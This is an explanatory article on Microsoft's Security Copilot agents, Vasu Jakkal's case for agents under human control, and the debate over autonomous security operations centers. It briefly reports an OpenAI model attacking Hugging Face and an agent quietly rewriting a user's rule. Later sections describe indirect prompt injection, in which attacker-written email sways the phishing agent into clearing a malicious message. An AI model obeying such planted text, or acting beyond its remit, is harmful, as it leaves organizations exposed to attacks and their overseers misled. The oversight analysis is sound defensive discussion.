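# Vasu Jakkal, Microsoft's Security Copilot agents and the autonomous security operations center

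## What Microsoft announced in March 2025

On 24 March 2025 Microsoft announced eleven AI agents for Security Copilot, its generative AI product for security staff. Six came from Microsoft and five from partner companies, and Microsoft (2025) promised previews for April. The agents were to take over routine work, such as sorting reports of suspicious email, while security teams remained "fully in control". The form of that control varies considerably between agents, and security teams exercise most of their control over the phishing agent after it has acted.

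Vasu Jakkal, then corporate vice president of Microsoft Security, presented the agents to the press. She had joined Microsoft in 2020 after about three years as chief marketing officer of the security company FireEye. At Microsoft she ran the business side of security, including strategy and marketing, and worked with engineers on product plans, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Vasu Jakkal Reveals Security Leadership Role Departure*. She announced her departure on LinkedIn on 30 June 2026, the month before Microsoft unveiled Project Perception, a more autonomous system of security agents.

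### One reported email

A security operations center (SOC) is the team and tools an organization uses to watch its systems, investigate alerts and respond to attacks. In a typical case, an employee gets an email that seems to come from the company's benefits provider and asks for a password. The employee finds it suspicious and presses the report button in Outlook. Microsoft Defender, which monitors for threats, then creates an alert, and the alert joins a queue.

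An analyst has to work out whether the email is a real threat. The analyst compares the sender's address with the provider's real one, opens the link and any attachment in an isolated environment where they can do no damage, and looks for a match in threat intelligence, which is information about known attackers and their methods. Security staff use the term triage for deciding which alerts are real threats, which are false alarms and which to handle first. If the email is harmless, the analyst marks the alert as a false positive and closes it. If it is phishing, an attempt to trick the recipient into giving something away, the alert is a true positive, and the analyst starts the slower work of finding out who else received the message, whether anyone clicked and whether the attacker now has a working password.

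Microsoft says that 90 percent of reported emails are harmless and that an analyst may need up to 30 minutes to clear each one, according to Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations*. At 30 minutes each, 100 reports would take 50 hours, including 45 spent on harmless emails.

Security Copilot could help with parts of this before Microsoft added agents. Microsoft announced it in 2023 and put it on sale in April 2024. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Copilot for Security General Availability* (2024), it summarized alerts, explained in plain language what a piece of malware or a script did, and gave step-by-step guidance for responding to an incident. But it was a chat assistant, so the analyst had to think of the question, read the answer and then do the work. In Axios' *Microsoft injects AI agents into security tools*, Jakkal called the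 product "more like question-answer" and recalled customers asking for something that would simply get the task done.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Security VP Reveals Security Copilot's Agentic AI Transition*, Jakkal defines an agent by three traits. It has more autonomy than ordinary automation, it can reason, meaning it can draw inferences from the data it receives, and it has context, memory and learning, so what users tell it changes its later results. This definition doesn't specify how much an agent may do before a person reviews its work. Customers decide part of that. Axios reported that they can set each agent's access and autonomy, and that staff can review and override its decisions.

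### The six Microsoft agents

Microsoft announced six agents, two of them in a single bullet point. Each works inside an existing Microsoft product: Defender for threats, Purview for data security, Entra for identity, Intune for device management, and Security Copilot for the briefing agent. The table follows Microsoft's product documentation, which is more specific than the announcement and describes one agent as less capable than the announcement did.

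| Agent | Input | Output | Where a person approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing triage (Defender) | An email that an employee has reported | A verdict with an explanation; false alarms closed, real threats left open | Nowhere before the verdict takes effect; analysts can change it afterwards |
| Data loss triage (Purview) | Alerts about sensitive data leaving the organization | Alerts sorted by urgency, with reasons | Nowhere before the sorting; people handle the alerts and can re-sort them |
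| Insider risk triage (Purview) | Alerts about risky activity by the organization's own users | Alerts sorted by urgency, with reasons | Nowhere before the sorting; people handle the alerts and can re-sort them |
| Conditional access optimization (Entra) | New users and apps, and the access policies in force | Suggested changes; new policies in a mode that blocks nobody | Before an existing policy changes, and before a new one takes force |
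| Vulnerability remediation (Intune) | Defender's data on weaknesses in managed devices | A ranked list of fixes with instructions | Before every fix, which staff carry out themselves |
| Threat intelligence briefing (Security Copilot) | Threat data and the organization's own vulnerabilities | A written report | Nowhere; the agent only reads data and reports |

The phishing agent, one of the six, starts automatically when an employee reports an email and Defender creates an alert. It analyzes the text, runs links and files in isolation, examines screenshots, and checks the results against threat intelligence and the organization's other security data. It uses a large language model to assess the evidence in each case, whereas older security automation follows rules that staff write in advance. If the agent classifies the email as a false alarm, it closes the alert. If it classifies the email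 as malicious, it leaves the incident open for an analyst, according to Microsoft's documentation.

The agent's permissions are narrow. It can read basic security data, use Security Copilot, read the content and metadata of emails, and manage alerts. These permissions don't let it delete a message, block a sender or lock an account, so the main risk is a wrong verdict. If the agent flags a harmless email, an analyst loses some minutes. Clearing a malicious email (a false negative) is much worse, because the email disappears from the open queue and nobody has to look at it again. The agent's error rate therefore matters more than its permissions, and Microsoft later ran a trial relevant to that rate.

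The agent explains each verdict in plain text and diagrams the steps behind it. An analyst who disagrees can change the classification and write down why. By default, that comment only goes into a log. To change the agent's behavior, the analyst has to tick a box. The software then turns the comment into a "lesson", checks it for conflicts with earlier feedback and shows a preview before saving it. Microsoft's example of good feedback, which would fit the email above, is that mail claiming to come from a benefits provider must originate from one named domain. Its example of bad feedback is "This email should be treated as phishing", which contains no rule the agent can apply to the next message. An administrator can reject a lesson later or pause the agent.

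Lessons can also do harm. In an example from Axios, the agent wrongly flags a training email, and the team tells it not to flag that vendor's messages again. If somebody later breaks into the vendor's mailbox, the agent could miss malicious emails sent from it. The agent treats a lesson as supporting evidence and still runs its other checks, which limits the risk but doesn't remove it.

In March 2026, a post on Microsoft's Defender blog, cristinadagamah's *Security Copilot in Defender* (2026), introduced the agent as the Security Alert Triage Agent, which now also handles some identity and cloud alerts. The rule about closing false alarms stayed the same. According to Microsoft's documentation, the feedback feature works only for email and collaboration alerts.

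The two Purview agents triage a different set of alerts, those from data loss prevention and insider risk tools. Data loss prevention tools raise an alert when, for example, someone sends a file full of card numbers to an outside address. Insider risk tools look for patterns in how an organization's own people handle its data. Microsoft's *Automate the triage of potential data and user risks to prioritize alerts* reported that organizations received an average of 66 data security alerts a day and that their teams reviewed 63 percent of them. The agents sort such alerts into "Needs attention" and "Less urgent" and give their reasons. An administrator chooses which policies the agents cover, and can move an alert from one group to the other and explain the change in ordinary language.

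Analysts work through the alerts in the order the agents have ranked them, and may never reach those at the bottom. The agents also leave some content unexamined by design. They handle only files up to 2 megabytes, and when a data loss alert involves ten or more files, they base the content summary on the ten that look riskiest. Microsoft tells customers to analyze by hand whatever the agents do not evaluate. The same page includes an example of an agent changing the meaning of an instruction. A user asks the data loss agent to focus on files with "more than five" card or social security numbers, and the agent writes a rule that counts five or more. The error is harmless in this case, but a user would have to read the rule to notice it.

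Conditional access is Entra's system of rules for who may sign in to what, and under which conditions, such as giving a second proof of identity besides the password. Gaps appear in these rules as an organization adds people and applications. The agent scans for them every 24 hours, covering up to 300 users and 150 applications in a run, and suggests a fix that an administrator can apply with one click. It can also create a new policy by itself, but only in "report-only" mode, which records what the policy would have done and blocks nobody until an administrator turns the policy on. According to Microsoft, the agent changes no existing policy without explicit approval, and customers can require approval even for the report-only drafts. Of the six agents, this one comes closest to what most people would understand by a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before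 it takes effect.

The vulnerability agent does less than Microsoft announced. Microsoft wrote that it "expedites Windows OS patches with admin approval", and Jakkal told Infosecurity Magazine that it automates the patching process. Microsoft's *Use the Vulnerability Remediation Agent* describes an agent that ranks weaknesses, explains them and recommends remedies, including an expedited Windows update when the severity score is 9.0 or higher out of 10. Staff then deploy the update themselves, and the "Mark as applied" button only records that they have done so. Someone also has to start each new assessment by hand, and the agent was still in preview in spring 2026. Its advice may be useful, but the agent falls short of the autonomy in Jakkal's definition.

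The briefing agent writes reports that combine Microsoft's threat intelligence with data on the organization's own weak points. The customer sets the industry, the region and how many days back to look. By default, the agent runs every seven days and emails the report to a chosen address. Microsoft says the same work takes an analyst hours or days. An error in a report could still mislead readers, but they would have to act on it before it did any harm.

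### The five partner agents

The partners' agents covered more scattered ground:

- OneTrust's Privacy Breach Response Agent analyzes a data breach and tells the privacy team what regulators require.
- Aviatrix's Network Supervisor Agent looks for the root cause of failed network connections.
- BlueVoyant's SecOps Tooling Agent assesses a SOC and its controls and recommends improvements.
- Tanium's Alert Triage Agent gives analysts context on each alert so that they can decide faster.
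- Fletch's Task Optimizer Agent forecasts which threat alerts matter most and ranks them.

By the wording of the announcement, all five inform or advise a person, and none closes cases the way the phishing agent does.

The partner agents were also at very different stages of development. Tanium had declared only an "intent to develop" its agent, and in June 2025 Microsoft's list of available partner agents included the other four but not Tanium's. Tanium (2025) announced that the finished version, renamed the Security Triage Agent, became generally available on 18 November, together with a variant that adds information about user identities.

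Fletch was an independent partner for the shortest time. On 29 April its chief executive, Wernick (2025), wrote in *The Task Optimizer Agent is coming soon to public preview* that the preview was still to come. On 2 June the application security company F5 announced in *How Agentic AI Simplifies Cybersecurity and Modern Threat Management* (2025) that it had bought Fletch. GeekWire reported that 13 of Fletch's 15 employees moved to F5, which planned to build the technology into its own platform. It is unclear whether Fletch's Security Copilot agent remained available for long after the sale, or what happened to the Aviatrix agent after that June list. Around January 2026 Microsoft was still promoting the work of the other three partners, BlueVoyant, OneTrust and Tanium.

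### Models, price and rollout

Jakkal told Infosecurity Magazine that the agents ran on GPT-4 models from OpenAI, which Microsoft had fine-tuned for security work with its own threat data. Microsoft later upgraded Security Copilot to GPT-4.1.

Microsoft priced the agents like the rest of Security Copilot, at 4 dollars an hour for each "security compute unit", a measure of computing capacity. Customers must reserve at least one unit and pay for it even when nothing runs, although Jakkal described the pricing as paying for what you use. One unit reserved around the clock costs 2,880 dollars over a 30-day month. Mary Jo Foley, who covers Microsoft for the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft, called this metered pricing "complex and confusing" on the day of the announcement (Foley (2025), in *Microsoft Readies New Security Copilot Agents*).

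Around the RSA security conference at the end of April 2025, Microsoft opened previews of the conditional access, vulnerability and briefing agents to selected customers, and promised previews of the phishing, Purview and partner agents over the following weeks. Microsoft's *Data security alert triage agent generally available* (2025) dated the general release of the Purview insider risk agent to between late November and mid-December, and the Purview data loss agent followed in December.

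At its Ignite conference in November 2025, Microsoft added twelve agents of its own, in preview, and more than thirty from partners to the 37 already available, so the original eleven were now a small part of the catalog. Customers had built over 370 more since September. The bigger change was to how Microsoft sold the product. Microsoft said in *Agents built into your workflow* (2025) that it would include Security Copilot in Microsoft 365 E5, the subscription that already bundles Defender, Entra, Intune and Purview. Customers get 400 compute units a month for every 1,000 user licenses, up to a maximum of 10,000 units, reached at 25,000 licenses. Microsoft planned to charge $6 for each additional unit. Existing Security Copilot customers with E5 were included first, and other E5 customers were to get 30 days' notice before Microsoft turned the product on for them. An administrator still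 has to set up the phishing agent and give it permissions, but E5 customers no longer have to buy Security Copilot separately before letting it close employees' phishing reports.

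## Jakkal's case for agents under human control

Jakkal wrote the March 2025 announcement, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Expands Security Copilot with AI Agents* (2025). She argued that attacks had "surpassed human capacity" and that agents were now a necessity. She filled in the reasoning in interviews about the launch. Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Attacks are growing in number and speed beyond what people can handle.
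2. Organizations can't hire enough people to catch up, because the people don't exist and training them takes too long.
3. The staff they do have lose time to a patchwork of security tools that don't fit together.
4. Attackers will use AI whatever defenders do.
5. Therefore defenders need AI that does part of the work itself.

Most of Jakkal's figures support the first two premises. Microsoft detected more than 30 billion phishing emails aimed at its customers in 2024. It counted 7,000 password attacks a second, up from 4,000 a year earlier. Attackers took an average of 72 minutes to reach a victim's data after the victim clicked on a phishing email. There were 4.7 million unfilled security jobs. Jakkal told Infosecurity Magazine that there were now thousands of security vendors, whose products most organizations struggled to integrate.

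A footnote in Microsoft's announcement cites "Microsoft internal data" for the 30 billion emails and the 7,000 attacks, so readers can't check either figure. In the Infosecurity interview, Jakkal named no source for the 72 minutes or the 4.7 million jobs. Eight months later she wrote of "more than four million" open roles and cited a World Economic Forum report.

### What the figures measure

The 30 billion emails are those that Microsoft detected across all its customers, about 82 million a day. The phishing agent starts work only when an employee reports an email, and employees report far fewer than that. Jakkal suggested that the agent takes on the full 30 billion. She told Infosecurity Magazine that it would look at "all this volume of data", and in TechRadar's *Another pair of eyes* she said that people couldn't triage 30 billion emails and that the agent now could.

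Most of what the agent sorts isn't phishing, since employees mostly report harmless emails. The number of reports an organization receives, multiplied by the minutes each one takes, would therefore be a better measure of the workload than the number of phishing emails in the world. If that number doubled but filters stopped the extra emails, an analyst's queue wouldn't get longer. A training course that made employees suspicious of newsletters could double the queue without any new attacks.

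The password figure has a similar problem. An attack rate of 7,000 a second is about 600 million a day, but analysts don't examine failed password guesses one at a time, and neither does any of the eleven agents. The conditional access agent comes closest, by suggesting better sign-in rules. Jakkal also cited the 84 trillion "signals" that Microsoft processes each day as a sign of exponential growth in attacks. That number would also rise if Microsoft gained customers or collected more data from each of them.

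The 72 minutes are more relevant. Suppose an analyst needs the full 30 minutes for each reported email and a real phishing email is third in the queue. The analyst reaches a verdict on it after 90 minutes. If someone clicked the link when the analyst started on the queue, a typical attacker has by then had access to data for 18 minutes. An agent that clears the two false alarms lets the analyst reach the real threat much sooner. This argument depends on delay, so it applies to any team with a queue, regardless of how many phishing emails Microsoft detects worldwide. It also assumes that somebody is free to respond, because the agent leaves real threats to people.

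The staff shortage is a reason to get some kind of help, but not necessarily agents. Employers could also raise pay, train more people, or tune their tools to produce fewer false alarms. Jakkal replied that hiring one professional takes months and that organizations lack people to do the training, which is a fair reason to want something faster. The patchwork of tools is mainly a reason to buy fewer tools that work together, which Microsoft sells with or without agents. Attackers' use of AI is a reason for defenders to use AI too, but not specifically agents, since Microsoft already sold an AI chat assistant.

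A narrower version of Jakkal's argument is still fairly strong. Security teams have more repetitive alerts than they have time to review, delays can be harmful, and extra staff are hard to find. These problems justify letting software do some of the sorting, but they don't establish whether it should close a case before a person has looked at it.

### From teacher to workforce

Jakkal's three requirements for an agent (autonomy; reasoning; and context, memory and learning) don't sharply distinguish agents from older software. Ordinary automation also runs without a prompt, so agents differ from it in autonomy only by degree. The learning may change more over time, because Jakkal expected agents that learn from users to learn later "from their own patterns as well". Such an agent could change its behavior without anyone writing or approving the lesson.

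To explain the change from assistant to agent, Jakkal told Infosecurity Magazine that people had looked at Security Copilot as a teacher and would now look at agents "as if they are their workforce", so that every defender had a team. The comparison is apt, and it also shows where the new risk comes from. The phishing agent closes alerts itself, so its mistakes, unlike a teacher's, can do harm without anyone acting on them.

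When the interviewer asked what she would say to security professionals who feared for their jobs, Jakkal answered that agents would help with the talent gap and free people for creative and strategic work. She offered no employment data. Her answer is plausible as long as vacancies outnumber candidates, although an employer with a capable agent might leave a vacancy open. She had just said that customers struggled to attract people early in their careers and to find anyone to train them. Sorting alerts is one way for beginners to learn the job, and she didn't say how they would learn it if agents did the sorting.

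### What "fully in control" covers

In the March announcement, Jakkal wrote that agents would let teams "autonomously handle" high-volume tasks, and in the same paragraph that security teams would stay "fully in control". She told Infosecurity Magazine that agents would complete tasks on a user's behalf, "of course, with human agency". She did not specify in either statement whether a person would have to approve an action before it took effect, or would inspect or reverse it afterward.

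The announcement promised approval in advance for Windows patches and for fixes to access policies, but the phishing agent gives explanations and accepts feedback only after it has reached a verdict. A customer could read "fully in control" as a promise that every agent needs approval in advance, which is not true of the phishing agent.

The other safeguards she described also work after the fact. A dashboard shows what the agents did and how, and audit logs let users review past actions. Jakkal said Microsoft wanted to show users the reasoning "because that's what builds confidence". These records are useful only if somebody reads them. If an agent closes 90 of 100 reports, a team would take back most of the work by checking all 90, but would probably miss any errors if it checked none. The practical answer is to check a sample, but Jakkal didn't say how large it should be.

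She also told TechRadar that the new tools would be another pair of eyes and hands, double-checking things to reduce human error. That describes an agent reviewing work a person has already done. But the phishing agent reviews emails first, and it may be the only reviewer of the ones it closes.

Jakkal proposed that software should make some of a security operations center's (SOC's) routine decisions alone, but she didn't propose a center without people. The phrase "autonomous SOC" doesn't appear in the March announcement.

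### Whether agents add risk

Infosecurity Magazine also asked how she could reassure users that the agents wouldn't bring new risks. Jakkal pointed to Microsoft's principles for responsible AI and to the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program that began in November 2023. The initiative's three principles are security by design, security by default and secure operations. She said this meant a checklist for the agents covering safety, privacy, security, fairness and inclusion, with quality and responsibility checks before launch. Microsoft also monitored specific controls and did regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

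Attacks on Microsoft itself were among the reasons for the program. Jakkal recalled those by Storm-0558, a group based in China, and Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group. Microsoft had since hired 14 deputy security chiefs, and its security leaders reported to the chief executive every week.

These practices for building and checking Microsoft's products would make a careless design less likely, but customers can't learn from them how often the phishing agent marks a malicious email as safe. Jakkal then returned to her argument that AI is necessary, warning that defenders would be "ten steps behind" without it.

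Her answer also left out a risk she had raised earlier in the interview. In a Microsoft survey, 88 percent of leaders in organizations using AI were worried about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. The phishing agent reads material that attackers may have written. A month later, at the RSA Conference in San Francisco, Jakkal said that organizations would have to audit their agents to stop attackers from hijacking them this way. She said that "AI must start with security," beginning with what agents can do and what they have access to (Friedman, 2025, *Microsoft executive calls for security considerations to address agentic artificial intelligence*).

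### From "fully in control" to "ambient and autonomous"

In the same keynote, on 28 April 2025, Jakkal said that Microsoft expected AI to move within two years from level zero autonomy, where it automates repetitive tasks, to level three, where it sets its own goals in pursuit of a larger result and might change its own models to achieve it, according to Digitpatrox's *Governance is an irreplaceable role*. Data Phoenix's *RSA 2025 recap* put the forecast at 18 to 24 months, or between late October 2026 and late April 2027 if counted from the keynote. It described the later agents as needing "minimal human oversight", which is the outlet's wording, not Jakkal's.

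Jakkal gave people a different job in this future, which was to define, direct and guide the agents and make sure they did what they were meant to do. She called this governance an "irreplaceable role". People would still have control, but it would be looser than if they approved each action, because a person could set an agent's purpose and never see most of the steps it took.

By November 2025 Jakkal was using stronger language. In Microsoft's *Ambient and autonomous security for the agentic era* (2025), she wrote that security must be "ambient and autonomous, like the AI it protects". SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft leans hard on autonomous security for AI agents* (2025) attributes the post to her. She concluded directly from the four million open roles that "human-scale defense alone cannot secure our digital future". Agents would still work "side by side" with security teams.

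The post also introduced predictive shielding, a Defender feature that predicts where an attacker will go next and blocks the route. Microsoft later described it as adjusting identity and access policies during an attack, and neither description includes an approval step. The conditional access agent, by contrast, must wait for a person's approval before it changes an existing policy. The difference is sensible because waiting does more harm during an attack. A wrong restriction is also likely to be noticed quickly because the user it locks out will complain, whereas nobody complains about a phishing report that the agent has wrongly closed.

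Jakkal spoke that month at Microsoft's Security Forum, an event for security leaders. According to Microsoft's summary, *Inside the Security Forum* (2025), she advised them to build oversight into AI systems from the start and warned that slow decisions would break an organization's resilience. These two goals can conflict, because waiting for approval slows decisions. Two of her colleagues, the threat specialists Sherrod DeGrippo and Crane Hassold, were firmer about human involvement, advising that secure-by-default "means nothing without human validation".

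Authorship is less certain for the next major post, Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI end to end* (2026), published on 20 March. A summary on ai-era.pages.dev, *Secure Agentic AI End-to-End*, names Jakkal, while SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft outlines agentic AI security strategy* (2026) credits only the company. The post repeats the phrase "ambient and autonomous" and announces that the expanded triage agent will "resolve repetitive low-value alerts at scale". Microsoft offered human expertise alongside the agents, including its own expert services "when you need them".

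Jakkal used the phrase herself the following week, at the 2026 RSA Conference. ITPro's *Observability will be key to agentic AI safety, says Microsoft Security exec* (2026) quotes her listing "human-reliant response" among older habits that attackers now exploit. She wanted agents that continuously find, test and fix the routes an attacker could take, in an "always on self defending loop". ITPro also reported, in its own words, that keeping humans in the loop would be crucial. If that means a person must approve each fix, the loop would have to pause before every one.

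Microsoft's recap of the conference, *Security innovation for the agentic era*, makes the slogan sound milder. It defines "ambient" as built into the environment and "autonomous" as "reducing the effort required for defenders to act". A chat assistant that wrote good summaries would meet the second definition. Yet Microsoft also warns in the recap that security models relying on human review "struggle to keep up". Francis deSousa, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, went further at the conference than Jakkal does in her published remarks. He said that a human in the loop was "just too slow" in many defensive processes during an attack by agents, according to *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try* (Witts, 2026).

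On 2 June 2026, four weeks before she announced her departure, Jakkal told CRN that agents were moving "from assistive to autonomous" and becoming part of the workforce. In CRN's *Microsoft’s Vasu Jakkal On Why AI Agents Need Human-Level Security Controls* (2026), she mostly discussed how to secure companies' AI agents in general. She said each agent should have its own identity, permissions that people have checked, and access that expires. These limits reduce the damage an agent can do if an attacker turns it into what she called a "double agent", but they do little about ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong verdict from the phishing agent.

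## The case against an autonomous security operations center

An autonomous security operations center (SOC) would detect, investigate and respond to attacks with no routine human involvement. Jakkal didn't propose one, but Microsoft has used the phrase to advertise the agents. When the phishing agent reached public preview in August 2025, *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025) promised "a more agile, autonomous SOC" and also said the agents would keep the customer's team in control.

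Analysts at Forrester and Gartner, two research firms that advise companies on technology, have said that an autonomous security operations center will never exist. They made their arguments before the current systems went on sale, and some of their premises have held up better than others.

### Attackers who break the rules

Forrester's *The “Autonomous SOC” Is A Pipe Dream* predates AI agents. Its main example is the "playbook", an automated series of fixed steps that staff write for a known situation. A playbook might isolate a computer, check a suspicious file, delete it and block whoever sent it. Each extra step narrows the range of cases the playbook fits. According to Forrester, security teams struggle to get much value from more than five to ten playbooks.

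Forrester's deeper argument is that attackers are creative, while security tools work within rules. Attackers look for gaps in those rules or attack the tools themselves. If a company logs everything its machines do, an attacker looks for a vulnerable employee instead. Forrester anticipated the objection that a computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. It answered that chess suits machines because both players accept a finite set of rules, whereas attackers don't accept any.

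Much of this is out of date. An agent built on a language model doesn't need staff to foresee every step, and AI can now find unexpected ways into a system too. Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* reported in July 2026 that MDASH, its team of agents for finding software flaws, scored 96 percent on the CyberGym benchmark when any input that crashed the code under test counted as a success. On the same day, Forrester's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right* mentioned an attack by an OpenAI model on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and warned that nobody wants a repeat. The "pipe dream" essay assumed that software can't go beyond the constraints people define for it. That assumption no longer looks safe, which weakens the case that machines lack the ingenuity for defense but also gives people a new reason to supervise them.

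Anton Chuvakin, a security consultant at Google Cloud who used to work at Gartner, makes the argument more carefully in *A Brief Guide for Dealing with ‘Humanless SOC’ Idiots*, which he calls a rant. The piece probably dates from around the start of 2025, since it cites a Gartner note titled "Predict 2025: There Will Never Be an Autonomous SOC". Chuvakin expects creative attackers to outsmart automated defenses in the short to medium term and makes no promises about the long term.

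### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Chuvakin's better argument is that much of what an analyst needs to know about a company's systems exists only in somebody's head, and the written records are often bad. He describes vendors who plan to look up a customer's equipment in an inventory last updated in 2008, or in a scanning tool that covers a third of the network. Some ask the customer to fix these problems before the AI is installed, although the problems have lasted for decades.

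A more capable model helps less here than one might hope. If an odd login every night comes from an old payroll server nobody documented, the model can guess at the cause but can't look it up. Montenegro (2026), in *Microsoft's Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert*, raised the same concern about Microsoft's newest system and added that real intrusions tend to start in these blind spots, such as accounts nobody manages. Agents can learn such facts from analysts' feedback, as the phishing agent does, but the center still depends on people who know them.

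Pete Shoard, an analyst at Gartner, made a different argument in The Nation's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (2025), published on 23 March, the day before Microsoft announced its agents. He wrote that complete automation is impossible because it would require flawless accuracy. That standard is too high, because human analysts make mistakes too. A company could reasonably hand a task to an agent once the agent's mistakes cost it less than the analysts' do. Shoard also wrote that ten new problems appear by the time a team has automated one. That was a good objection to playbooks, which take time to write, but it is weaker against agents that can handle a new kind of case without a new script.

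### What happens to the analysts

Shoard's warning about skills has held up better. Gartner predicts that basic analysis skills will erode in 75 percent of SOC teams by 2030, as training shifts from investigating threats to building automation and as expertise moves to vendors and outsourcing firms. Shoard's article offers no measurements to support this forecast. But the argument applies even if AI is capable, because the better an agent gets at sorting alerts, the less practice people have at it, and the same people are supposed to notice when the agent is wrong.

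A little evidence on staffing comes from Forrester's May 2026 study of Microsoft's security products, published with a summary about Security Copilot that draws on two in-depth interviews. A government organization with a security team of nine had avoided hiring two more people, and a professional services firm with a team of 18 to 22 had avoided hiring four. So at least some employers use the product to hire fewer people. If those jobs would have been junior ones, fewer people will learn the work. But the government manager said that Security Copilot guided junior analysts through investigations, which could help them learn.

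Microsoft commissioned this study, supplied the customers' names and commented on the draft, although Forrester kept editorial control. Forrester publishes skeptical essays about autonomous security and also sells studies to Microsoft on the benefits of Microsoft's products. Two customers that Microsoft picked are weak evidence of how well the product works, but somewhat better evidence of what customers use it for.

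### The case for letting agents act

Some vendors say autonomy is close. In *Building a Trusted Autonomous SOC Beyond Human Scale*, Mitra, writing for Splunk, which sells security operations software, calls the autonomous SOC "real". He cites research by the analyst firm Omdia in which 56 percent of organizations believed they could have a fully autonomous SOC within three years, and 65 percent already used AI agents in security operations. In the same research, 84 percent described their current approach as AI-assisted or AI-augmented rather than fully autonomous.

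The first figure measures what organizations expect, which may differ from what they manage to build. Much of the public disagreement is also about the word "autonomous". Mitra lists human oversight among the essential requirements of a "trusted autonomous SOC", so what he describes isn't autonomous in the sense that Forrester and Gartner reject.

The speed of attacks is a stronger argument for autonomy. Microsoft (2026) described a phishing campaign that took about fourteen days in 2025, and more recent, comparable activity that took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. The government organization in Forrester's study staffs its SOC only from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. An 85-minute attack that began just after 7 p.m. would end by about 8:30, more than ten hours before staff returned. If a person had to approve every response, the SOC could not respond that night.

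Chuvakin conceded that AI without any humans was already close to matching a bad SOC, and joked that forwarding every alert by email would match one too. But a mediocre agent may well be an improvement for an organization with nobody on duty at night. The organization could also pay for an on-call analyst or an outside service, so the argument supports having some night cover, but not necessarily an agent.

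Commentary on the March 2025 launch mostly fell between the two camps. Axios noted that only a small group of established security vendors had released agents that could act autonomously. Aragon Research's *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Security Agents* said that whether Microsoft's agents were a game-changer or just hype would depend on their accuracy and adaptability in real use and on how well they fitted a customer's other tools. It advised companies to run pilots first. Case (2025), in *Is Microsoft’s AI-Powered Security Copilot Changing the Future of SecOps?*, expected full autonomy to take time because organizations were wary of decisions made by AI, and suggested that they might later move from AI working "with" their teams to AI working "for" them. Because these commentators were reacting to an announcement, they could offer little useful advice beyond running pilots.

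Case and Montenegro both work for Futurum, which discloses in Montenegro's article that it does or has done paid work for many technology companies, including those the article mentions. Chuvakin works for Google, which competes with Microsoft and released its own team of security agents in May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats*. Google has a reason to criticize rivals, but it also wants customers to trust agents, so Chuvakin's skepticism doesn't simply serve his employer.

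### Which decisions, and how many

Jakkal and the skeptics all want to keep people in the SOC, but they differ over which decisions an agent may make alone. Chuvakin addressed this at Gartner's Security and Risk Management Summit, probably the one in June 2025, by sorting the work into three groups, Cybersecurity Dive reported. He called using AI to analyze alerts "very worthwhile", if narrow. He considered patching old systems, responding to intrusions and certifying regulatory compliance plausible but risky. He refused to believe that AI would soon manage strategic risk analysis, crisis communication or the hunt for the best state-backed hackers.

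Microsoft's 2025 agents fit this scheme fairly well. The vulnerability agent only recommends patches. Axios reported that one of the eleven can draft letters notifying regulators of a data breach, which comes close to crisis communication. The phishing agent does work that Chuvakin approved of, but he described it as reducing the mental load on people, and the agent also closes the alerts it judges harmless. A product can analyze alerts without closing them, but closing them accounts for most of the time saved and also hides mistakes.

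The other disagreement is about whether human oversight remains meaningful as the volume grows. Upendra Mardikar, security chief of the financial company TIAA, told the summit that a human must stay in the loop, and Jose Veitia of Red Ventures wanted every action validated. Dennis Xu of Gartner doubted that employees could keep up even with how fast companies build agents, and proposed that agents eventually monitor other agents.

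Some rough arithmetic supports Xu. Axios cited research by the security company Vectra AI which found that some teams see more than 4,400 alerts a day. In November 2026 Microsoft said that its triage agent could handle about 80 percent of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. For a team with 4,400 alerts, that would be about 3,500 verdicts a day. Checking each for one minute would take 59 hours, which is a full day's work for more than seven analysts. Nobody will assign that many people to the task, so "every action validated" has to mean either that people check a sample or that they approve only the few actions with serious consequences. Microsoft chose approval for serious actions in Perception. That protects against a rash action, but it doesn't reveal a real attack that an agent has dismissed.

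### Email written to mislead the agent

Because the phishing agent reads email from attackers, it is exposed to the indirect prompt injection that Jakkal had warned about. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is examining as text, and it can confuse the two. An attacker could therefore write an email meant to sway the agent's verdict as well as fool the recipient.

Because the agent has narrow permissions, a successful attack would most likely produce a false negative, in which the agent overrules an employee who was right to report the email. Many customers use the same agent, so a trick that worked on one might work on others.

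Microsoft has described its precautions in more detail than their results. Axios reported that internal testers worked with the product teams throughout development to look for security risks in the agents, but it gave no findings. *Microsoft Targets AI Era Threats* (2026), in Redmond Channel Partner, reported that by July 2026 Defender could inspect the prompts and responses of agents that customers build with two Microsoft tools, Copilot Studio and Foundry. Microsoft has since added protection on Windows computers that can block malicious instructions before an agent acts on them, but its examples are coding assistants and the ChatGPT desktop app, not the phishing agent. These safeguards suggest that Microsoft considers the danger real, but a customer still needs to know how often a misleading email would change the phishing agent's verdict before letting the agent close alerts unchecked.

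### Microsoft Perception

Manipulation and ordinary errors can both spread further when agents pass their results to one another, as they do in Microsoft's next system, Project Perception, announced on 27 July 2026. *Microsoft's Latest Security Play* (Foley, 2026) reports that it was the first major product under the new head of security, Hayete Gallot, who had rejoined Microsoft from Google in February.

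Perception coordinates three kinds of agents. Red agents simulate attacks to find weaknesses, blue agents sort and investigate alerts, and green agents repair and harden systems. A Perception "playbook" starts from an outcome the customer wants, and the software assigns agents to the steps. In Microsoft's first demonstrations, which covered only web applications, green agents could write a fix for a flaw and submit it to the developers for review.

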